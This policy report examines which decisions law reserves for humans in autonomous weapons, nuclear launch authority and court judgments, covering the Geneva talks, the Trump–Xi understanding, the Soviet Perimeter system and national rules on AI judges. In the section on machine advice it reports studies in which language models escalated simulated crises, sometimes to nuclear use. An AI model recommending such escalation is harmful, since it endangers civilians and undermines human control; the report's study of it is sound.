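The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons, and repeated the proposal in November 2026, as Anews reports. The first tier would ban weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that directly target humans. The second would restrict all others. Since 2021 the organisation has suggested limiting the kinds of target, the area and duration of use, and the number of attacks, and ensuring that people can supervise the weapon and switch it off.

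The two bans in the first tier rest on different grounds. The ban on unpredictable weapons is performance-based, since it would stop applying to a weapon once engineers could show what it would do. The ban on targeting people is a reservation in this report's sense. Soldiers could still lawfully kill enemy soldiers, but no weapon could select a person to kill. Part of the reason is practical, because it is so difficult to distinguish a fighter from a civilian or from a fighter who is surrendering. The Red Cross also has an ethical objection to leaving a person's death to sensors and software, which would still apply if sensors improved.

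A drone that attacks only tanks would fall in the second tier, even though tanks have crews. The proposal therefore lets only humans choose a person as the target, but it doesn't require a human to make every decision that kills someone. This is a weakness if the objection is that machines shouldn't decide who dies. It makes more sense if the concern is errors, since tanks are rarely civilian.

### The Geneva negotiations

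The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were the main opponents of opening treaty negotiations at the December 2021 review conference, while 40 countries wanted new law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons. China was one of the 40, but it supported banning only the use of such weapons, not their development.

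In early September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on "elements for an instrument", a list of what new rules might contain, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) treats the list as a ready basis for a protocol that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The final text was weaker than the draft. American and Russian delegates had several provisions removed on the last day, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. One of these would have required a person to verify a military target identified by AI before a strike. Others would have required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably", and states to take ethical considerations into account.

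The deleted verification rule would have come close to reserving the decision for humans when AI identified the target, though much would have depended on what counted as verifying. The account of its deletion comes from three anonymous sources who knew about the closed sessions. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a fuller Ukrainian summary, describes about 15 hours of amendments, with roughly ten lawyers on each of the two delegations, twice as many as other countries had, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up.

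In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Such a resolution isn't binding, and most of the world's states could pass it even if the main arms producers objected.

The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. By midweek, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some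 formal meetings, according to The News' *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*.

The parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president said the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). He said the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. If the ban covers only weapons that are already unlawful, it will add much less than the Red Cross proposal would.

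Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both are right. The experts now have a task and a deadline, but the states that kept binding rules out of the mandate in 2026 will have the same veto in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, perhaps through the General Assembly. Governments did something similar for the treaties that ban landmines and cluster munitions. The states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join. Russia, China and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and five European countries that fear a Russian attack, including Poland and Finland, have since left it. But a Red Cross legal adviser quoted by Glavcom argues that such treaties have changed how armies use weapons, and cites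 landmines as an example.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Two days before the Geneva conference ended, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, at a summit of Pacific economies. They had already agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The public knows about their understanding on military AI mainly from US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC on 20 November.

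AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that, under the two leaders' understanding, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI, and that SI must not act autonomously in "major military actions". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Later in the interview he put the commitment differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

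The first version covers any military decision, while the others cover only major actions or operations. All of them are weaker than reserving the decision for a human, because a person can be involved in a decision without making it. Even a major operation ordered by a general and carried out by autonomous weapons would satisfy Bessent's last version. The understanding as he described it is therefore compatible with everything Directive 3000.09 allows.

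No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would check compliance.

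Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must remain with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The understanding may still be useful, since each government can cite the promise if the other openly breaks it. It covers more than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but unlike that statement, it does not make clear which decisions it means.

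### Contracts and bills

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted its contract with the Pentagon to guarantee that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, a guarantee no law had provided. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump then tried to bar every federal agency from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to class Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label that exists to guard the military against foreign sabotage. Anthropic responded by suing.

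No American law specifically prohibits autonomous weapons, and the directive provides a way to approve them. By accepting Hegseth's condition that use be "lawful," Anthropic would therefore have given up most of what it was asking for.

There is a serious argument for Hegseth's position. Voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and an army can't easily plan around software whose supplier might withdraw it during a war. To address this, the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block or disable AI the military depends on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. But a supplier that declines to sell for a particular purpose isn't commanding the army, and the government can buy from someone else. That also makes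 a contract a poor way to reserve a decision for humans, because it covers only one supplier's product and a competitor may accept the terms that Anthropic refused.

A statute would bind the department whatever it bought. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act in June 2026. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, the two bills are meant to preserve human accountability and judgment and to protect human skills as the military adopts AI. Those skills matter because an officer who has never chosen a target without software is in a weak position to question the software's choice. Congress hadn't passed either bill by late November. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that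 a Senate panel also approved rules that summer, though a committee's approval doesn't make them law.

### Could machines follow the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons might one day obey humanitarian law better than human soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes shoot too early out of fear, or kill out of anger or revenge. A robot can wait to be sure, because nobody dies if it is destroyed. It could also record what it saw, and it wouldn't cover up for fellow soldiers. Arkin cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The June memorandum makes the milder claim that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

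If Arkin is right, more civilians would die if the decision were reserved for humans. That is much worse than making a litigant wait longer for a human judge, and supporters of a ban have to take that possibility seriously.

A common reply is that machines can't yet do what Arkin hopes for. Recognising that a man is trying to surrender is harder than recognising a tank, and an enemy will look for ways to fool the software. Judging proportionality is harder still, because experienced commanders disagree about it, so there are no agreed answers to test a machine against. These are good reasons for caution now, but they depend on how well machines perform, and nobody can be sure how long they will hold.

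Another reply is that Arkin makes the wrong comparison, because an army can also use software that recognises a hospital or a surrendering soldier to stop a human from firing. A rule that let the machine block an attack but never start one would capture much of the benefit Arkin describes while still requiring a human to decide to attack. This seems to me the best answer for attacks on people in places where civilians live. It doesn't work when there is no time for a human to decide, as with incoming missiles, or when the enemy has jammed the radio link to a drone, which is one of the main military reasons for autonomy.

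Better software also wouldn't guarantee that fewer civilians die. Commanders still decide how much civilian harm to accept, and a lenient commander can use an accurate estimate of that harm as easily as a strict one can. AP notes that civilian deaths in Gaza and Lebanon soared while Israel was using American AI tools to track targets, though this doesn't show that the tools caused them. Autonomous weapons could also make attacks cheaper and faster, so total harm might rise even if each attack became more careful. And a flaw in the software would be in every copy, whereas one soldier's fear doesn't necessarily spread to the others.

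Many critics care most about accountability, which Human Rights Watch warns autonomous weapons would erode. If a weapon kills a family by mistake, its operator may not have intended or foreseen the deaths, and war crimes prosecutors usually have to prove intent, foresight or something similar. But the commander who chose to use the weapon can still be held responsible for that choice, and armies often fail to punish humans who kill civilians by mistake. Autonomous weapons would leave a gap in accountability, but a smaller one than critics suggest, and a law that made commanders liable for reckless use would narrow it further.

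The dignity argument is less persuasive in war than in a courtroom. A defendant facing prison can reasonably expect somebody to consider her as an individual, but the law permits armies to kill a soldier with artillery fired from 20 kilometres away, without any such consideration. One can reply that armies should stop treating people this way rather than extend the practice, but that objection applies to much of modern warfare, not just to autonomous weapons.

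The argument from leverage is stronger here. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, but autonomous weapons would refuse only if someone had designed them to, even if they could reliably tell combatants from civilians on a battlefield. This danger is greatest outside war, where Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply and the Geneva talks, which concern armed conflict, offer little protection.

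## Who may decide to launch nuclear weapons?

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no law requires anyone else to agree. But the president's choice is one step in a chain, and machines already do much of the work in the other steps. If enemy missiles appeared to be on their way, the chain would run roughly like this:

1. Early warning: satellites pick up the heat of a launch, and radars later track the missile.
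2. Assessment: officers judge whether the signals show a real attack, how large it is and where it is heading.
3. Advice: commanders brief the president and present options for a response.
4. Order: the president chooses, and uses a code to prove who is speaking.
5. Execution: the Pentagon transmits an encoded order, and crews check it and launch.

A missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026, *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*). All five steps have to fit into that time for the president to respond before impact.

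A promise that a human will decide may cover only the fourth step, the order to launch, though the earlier steps can matter as much. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a rule that reserved only the launch order for a human would have let software do his job.

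### What the commitments cover

The broadest American commitment, made in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and repeated in its 2024 framework, is to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France used almost the same words in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning, assessment and advice, but only to "critical" actions, and none of the three governments has published a list of those.

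In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed banning the use of federal money for autonomous nuclear launch, but Congress didn't pass the ban. It adopted a narrower provision in the defence authorisation act for 2025, a statement of policy with no penalty attached. The provision declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". It covers how a launch decision is carried out and assumes that the president makes it, but doesn't mention the use of AI in early warning or in advising the president.

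If the 2024 framework was among the Biden guidance that Trump rescinded in June 2026, the strongest remaining American text is the act of Congress, which omits the word "informing".

The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 is narrower still, since it concerns only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It would be compatible with an early-warning system run entirely by software, and with a machine-written list of options as long as a person chose from it.

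| Step | "Informing and executing" formula (US, Britain, France) | US defence act for 2025 | Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Resolution 80/23 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Human role in critical actions | Not covered | Not covered | Human control and oversight |
| Assessment | Human role in critical actions | Not covered | Not covered | Human control and oversight |
| Advice | Human role in critical actions | Not covered | Not covered | Human control and oversight |
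| Order | Human decides | Assumes that the president decides | Human decides | No system may initiate the decision |
| Execution | Human role in critical actions | Human must act | Not covered | Human control and oversight |

### The vote on resolution 80/23

The last column of the table comes from *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico introduced and the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not they use AI. These systems cover everything from watching for an attack to transmitting a launch order. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

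"Demands" is a strong word for a draft that is not binding. Mexico's delegate assured the other members that the draft created no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents, and six of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

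Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution, although its preamble quotes British and French policy and the text cites the US statement with China. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) sets out the reasons that several governments gave. The three Western powers complained that the resolution ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. Pakistan said that the text overlooked differences in how the nuclear powers manage their systems and what they disclose.

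None of these objections implies that a state wants to let machines launch missiles. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That is plausible, because a state can quietly revise its own policy of human control but would have to explain to other states why it was departing from a UN standard.

### What 2026 added

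Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopt their conclusions by consensus. The 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it added no agreed commitment.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, nine months after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Their declaration repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) goes through the text almost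 phrase by phrase, and none of the passages it quotes mentions AI.

Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI on the same trip, but it didn't include Putin and, as Bessent described it, didn't single out nuclear weapons. A joint commitment to human control that included Russia would have been new. Resolution 80/23 could cite declarations from only four of the nine nuclear-armed states, not including Russia.

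At a UN conference in early December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, as WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports.

### Perimeter

No other state is known to have come as close as the Soviet Union to automating nuclear retaliation. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave an order, so the country built Perimeter, a system that went into service in the mid-1980s and that Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 book by the journalist David Hoffman, describes how the system worked, based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it.

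The leadership first had to activate the system in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation, and the system checked whether the links to the military command still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

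Perimeter therefore automated the warning, much of the assessment and the transmission of the order, but left officers to launch the command rockets. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. By the definitions in this report, the officers were in the loop. But they were junior and cut off from their superiors, and they had little means of checking the sensor data. It is hard to say how much judgment they could have exercised, though one of them might have refused.

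Perimeter was also meant to make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will happen even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This argument for such a system holds even if the enemy doesn't know the system exists. Deterrence works only if the enemy knows, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

### The advantage of an automated threat

A state might also want an automated launch system to make its threats more believable. Carrying out a threat against a nuclear-armed enemy would probably lead to the state's own destruction, so the enemy has reason to expect it to back down. The strategist Herman Kahn compared this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine similarly gives up the ability to back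 down.

Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations tested whether people would believe a nuclear threat. They surveyed more than 100 sitting British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public, according to a summary by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti. Participants read about a Russian attack on Estonia in which Russia threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version, humans would decide whether to carry out the threat, and in the other, an automated system would strike when it detected the intervention.

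Members of the public who read about the automated threat were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons. MPs who read about it were about 9% more likely to support abandoning the defence of Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects moderate, and most participants didn't change their position.

The result for MPs is unreliable because, if half of them read each version, a gap of nine percentage points would amount to about five people. People answering a questionnaire also don't face the consequences of being wrong. Still, even a small advantage could tempt a leader who was losing a war, and a state might gain it without building the system. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government could falsely claim to have the system, and that the uncertainty alone might make an adversary back down.

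### The case for an American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, that the United States may need an AI system that would detect an attack and direct American forces to respond as the president had chosen in advance. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles shorten the time between warning and impact. Lowther and McGiffin argued that a president would at some point have no time to decide, and that an enemy who believed this might risk a first strike.

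Under this proposal, a human would arguably still make the decision, since a president would choose the responses. But the president would choose them before knowing whether the attack was real, what had caused it or who was still alive. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly supported military AI, said soon afterwards that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

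Lowther and McGiffin are right that warning times could shrink, but their case for an automated system assumes that the United States must respond quickly. Submarines hidden at sea can survive a first strike and respond hours or days later. As long as they remain hard to find, an enemy gains little by leaving the president ten fewer minutes to decide. Time pressure is much more serious for a country with few submarines or vulnerable ones, which may be why an automated system would appeal more to a weaker nuclear power than to the United States.

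False alarms are the main danger. A warning system might never miss an attack and raise a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, about once every 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day were one in a million, then over a million days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so roughly 99% of alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, and the chance of an attack would rise in a crisis, but they illustrate why an accurate warning system isn't enough when attacks are so rare.

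### Machine warning and machine advice

Amoroso and colleagues doubt the more modest hope that AI could process sensor data faster and leave the president more time to think. Even a system with an excellent test record might make a rare mistake, perhaps one that no human observer would make, so officers would have to check each alarm. Checking could use up the minutes the system saved, especially if nobody could see why it had raised the alarm.

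Testing doesn't remove the problem, because nobody has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so there are few data on which to train or test such a system. Courts have thousands of past cases, and evidence could one day show that software judges them better than people do. It is much harder to see what evidence could show that software is better at nuclear warning, so the performance-based argument for keeping humans in charge should last longer here than in most domains.

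The main experimental evidence on AI advice about nuclear launches comes from simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five language models by having each run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Every model showed some form of escalation, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games between three newer models, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of them.

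These studies give a reason not to let a model draft a president's options unsupervised, particularly since people under time pressure tend to accept what a machine recommends. They don't show what a model would advise in a real crisis, because nobody dies in a simulation, a language model may treat one as a story, and listing nuclear strikes among the options encourages their use.

It is unclear how much American nuclear command already uses AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission for analysing large streams of data. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon is adopting AI mainly for planning, intelligence and office work, and that nuclear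 uses are "taking a back seat". Both accounts could be true if Strategic Command uses AI mostly for analysis.

### Why agreement was easier, and hard to check

Governments have gone further towards reserving nuclear launch decisions for humans than decisions about conventional weapons, where the Geneva talks are stuck. Launch decisions are extremely rare, so requiring a human to make them adds almost no burden in ordinary times. An error could kill millions of people, including citizens of the state that made it. Each nuclear power also benefits if its rivals keep control of their weapons, since a mistake by a Russian computer, for example, would be a disaster for the United States.

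The promise to keep a human in charge also does not change the balance of forces, because it applies equally to small and large arsenals. China rejects limits on warheads because it has just over 600, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is much harder to verify than to make. Satellite images can show missile silos but not the software running in a command bunker. States keep these systems secret because an enemy who understood them could attack or deceive them. Even an inspector who got in would learn only how the system worked that day, since engineers could change a setting afterwards. Perimeter illustrates this problem because Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. Inspections also couldn't show whether a president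 had weighed the evidence or accepted the first option on a screen.

### Making human control work

Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to design systems around the people who use them, assign responsibility clearly within the chain of command, and train staff to resist automation bias. They would put these measures in a treaty or, failing that, in national doctrine and military manuals. National rules are less ambitious but more realistic, since a government can enforce them without showing its systems to a rival.

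Schwartz and Horowitz propose turning the American-Chinese commitment into a binding international ban on automated launch, backed by national laws. They also recommend stronger second-strike forces, which would reduce the fear that leads states to build systems like Perimeter. Finally, they recommend NATO exercises on responding to an automated threat, which could help even if a hostile state never signed the ban.

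In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient. He too wants a formal commitment, ideally binding, and suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could only stop a machine, so humans would keep the launch decision. But a faulty one might also block a legitimate order, which would worry nuclear planners as much as an accidental launch.

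Kimball's most useful proposal is that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A president who doesn't have to respond before the missiles land can wait for better information, and officers can question an automated warning without fearing that the delay will be fatal. The drawback is that an attack might destroy many land-based missiles before they could be used. The United States would take less risk than most nuclear-armed states because so much of its arsenal is at sea. China has less protection of that kind, and the Pentagon believes China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack.

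## Must a human judge decide a court case?

No country appears to let software decide contested court cases without a judge, and many constitutions would probably forbid it. Few constitutions state such a rule, though. Courts and legislators have only recently begun to write one down, usually with a list of tasks AI may do for a judge.

### Where the requirement comes from

Germany's constitution is one of the clearest on this question. Article 92 of the Basic Law entrusts judicial power to judges, Article 97 makes them independent and protects them from removal, and Article 101 guarantees everyone their "lawful judge". The German Judiciary Act, an ordinary statute, adds that a judge must be a German citizen with legal training and the necessary "social competence". These provisions would make little sense if software could be a judge.

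Even so, German courts issue some enforceable orders without a judge. A creditor can apply for a payment order, and the courts process these applications by computer without examining whether the debt exists. If the debtor doesn't object, the creditor can get an enforcement order with the same effect as a default judgment, so the debtor may have to pay a debt that nobody has checked. A debtor who objects gets an ordinary court case, so in practice Article 92 reserves disputed claims for judges.

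International law is less explicit. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, gives people a right to a hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal". Margaret Satterthwaite (2025), the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that this right requires access to a human judge. The committee that oversees the covenant treats the right to such a tribunal as absolute, so if she is correct, no backlog of cases could justify an exception.

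Satterthwaite spends only a few sentences on why a "tribunal" must mean a human judge. Some judges she consulted said that family cases need human understanding, or that a defendant's dignity requires a human to determine guilt. Others said that AI can't reason and therefore can't give a reasoned decision. That last argument has become harder to defend, because language models now write legal reasons that look much like a judge's.

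Judicial independence is a better argument for requiring a human judge. Somebody has to choose, train and update the software, and if the government or its contractor does this, the government gains influence over the judge in the many cases where it is a party. Even software that only assigns cases to judges can cause suspicion. Satterthwaite describes a Polish system that gave one judge 56 cases in a single draw while others received few or none. A Warsaw court has asked the EU's Court of Justice about the system, whose source code remains unpublished. But a judiciary could in principle build and control its own AI judge, so this argument doesn't rule out every AI judge.

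It is also unclear whether Satterthwaite wants litigants to have a right to a human judge or wants to reserve decisions for human judges. She writes that people with small claims should not be "required to forfeit the right to human adjudication", which suggests that they could choose to give it up. But she also reports that the judges she consulted agreed AI must never make final decisions, and that rule would apply even to litigants who preferred an AI decision.

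"Access" to a human judge might also mean only the right to appeal to one. The European Court of Human Rights has long allowed bodies that aren't independent tribunals to make initial decisions in some civil and disciplinary matters, as long as a court can fully review those decisions. It is stricter about serious criminal charges. A court could extend this reasoning to software that makes the initial decision in small claims.

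The Polish journal article *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") finds an implicit requirement of a human judge in both the covenant and the European Convention on Human Rights, and recommends making it explicit. That is sensible, because human judges would interpret an implicit requirement, and they have an interest in whether their own role is reserved for humans.

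### Estonia's robot judge

Writers on AI judges often say that Estonia already has one. The story comes from a March 2019 Wired article, which reported that the justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for disputes over less than €7,000.

In February 2022 the ministry denied that it was developing an AI judge to replace human judges, either for small claims or for court procedure in general. Estonia does have an electronic procedure for undisputed money claims, much like the German one, and the ministry has looked for ways to automate more of the routine steps in court. Neither involves software that decides disputes.

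### Rules on who decides

India's draft regulations on AI in courts are among the most detailed. The Supreme Court of India's notice *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) includes the full draft and sets a 15 July deadline for public comments. Regulation 4 reserves for judicial officers the "ultimate authority to determine matters of law, fact and justice". Regulation 20 forbids courts to reach any judgment, order or finding by algorithm alone, or solely on the basis of AI-generated material. It also forbids AI to adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop, requires judges to treat its output as advisory, and bans risk scores outright. No authority may relax these prohibitions.

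The word "solely" sets a weak limit, because a judge who reads an AI system's recommended outcome, glances at the file and agrees hasn't relied solely on AI. Regulation 20 does require "independent judicial evaluation" of such output, but the draft doesn't explain what that involves. Regulation 8 requires officers to verify AI output but lets them skip this if they record their reasons. The draft also contains a presumption in favour of adopting AI, so courts must record reasons for refusing an AI tool. A judge under pressure to clear cases might find it easier to justify using a tool than rejecting one.

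The regulations were still a draft in late November 2026. ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant called them a draft on 1 October. Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges* reports that on 28 November D. Y. Chandrachud, a former chief justice, proposed changes to make before the court finalises them. He wants independent audits, training for district judges, and a way for litigants to challenge errors such as mistranslations. The draft already lets people seek relief if a prohibited use of AI harms them, but a mistranslation by an approved tool isn't a prohibited use. Even after the court adopts the rules, each High Court's chief justice would decide when they take effect in the courts below.

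In China, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bar AI from making decisions in place of judges, however far the technology advances. The reason for the rule therefore does not depend on how well AI performs. Courts may use AI output only as a reference, and users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

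Chinese judges may have less freedom in practice. Five months before the Opinions appeared, Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the Supreme People's Court claimed AI had a role in every verdict. He also reported that judges who rejected the system's recommendation had to explain why in writing. The Opinions' right to refuse AI help may have been meant to ease that pressure. But the Opinions also let courts use AI output to supervise judges. Satterthwaite cites research that Chinese courts use AI to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which rewards agreement with the model. A judge who can legally ignore a recommendation may still follow it if disagreeing damages her record.

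Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the courts' administration, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. It bars judges from using generative AI to decide cases autonomously and holds them fully responsible for the result. It also bans systems whose output nobody can review or change. Courts may use software that draws conclusions about how the law applies to the facts of a case, but the resolution classes it as "high-risk" and requires stricter supervision. India's draft is stricter here and forbids courts to use AI to predict the outcome of disputes.

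Colombia's rule comes from a 2023 case in which a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical fees and included the answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 (T-323) that the judge hadn't violated due process, because he had already reached his decision when he consulted the chatbot. It also held that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, and ordered the body that administers the courts to issue guidance.

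Under recital 61 of the EU's AI Act, final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". But recitals help courts interpret a law and create no duties of their own. The binding part of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Developers and courts will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, but those requirements don't reserve the decision for a judge. In Europe, whether a human judge must decide a case depends mostly on national constitutions.

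UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) also call for human oversight and human decisions, but they bind no court. Satterthwaite recommends them as a starting point for judiciaries that want to write their own rules.

Judicial guidance in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, reminds judges that they are personally responsible for material produced in their name and gives practical advice on which tasks suit AI. It only briefly covers whether AI may decide cases, presumably because nobody there thinks it may.

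### From listing to deciding

Most court work isn't deciding, and the rules treat the other tasks very differently.

| Task | India's 2026 draft | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing and sorting cases | Allowed with approval and supervision | Not high-risk if purely administrative | Brazil: low risk |
| Translation | Allowed if a person checks accuracy | Not mentioned | |
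| Summary | Allowed with approval and supervision | High-risk if it helps a judge interpret facts | England: useful, but the judge must check it |
| Legal research | Allowed with approval and supervision | High-risk | England: not recommended for finding new law the judge can't verify |
| Drafting a judgment | Not on the list of approved uses, so needs separate written approval | High-risk if the tool applies law to facts | Kerala: banned. Brazil and China: allowed, but the judge remains responsible |
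| Deciding | A human judge must decide | Recital 61 only | China: a human judge, however good AI becomes |

The order in which cases are listed doesn't settle who wins, but it affects how long people in pretrial detention stay there, and a litigant usually has no good way to appeal against her place in the queue. Lawyers could also game listing software. Eklavya Dwivedi, a lawyer at India's Supreme Court, told Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* that an AI tool would have only the pleadings to work from, and that lawyers often describe their case in whatever way helps the client. He suggests that courts penalise inaccurate pleadings, and otherwise sees no serious danger.

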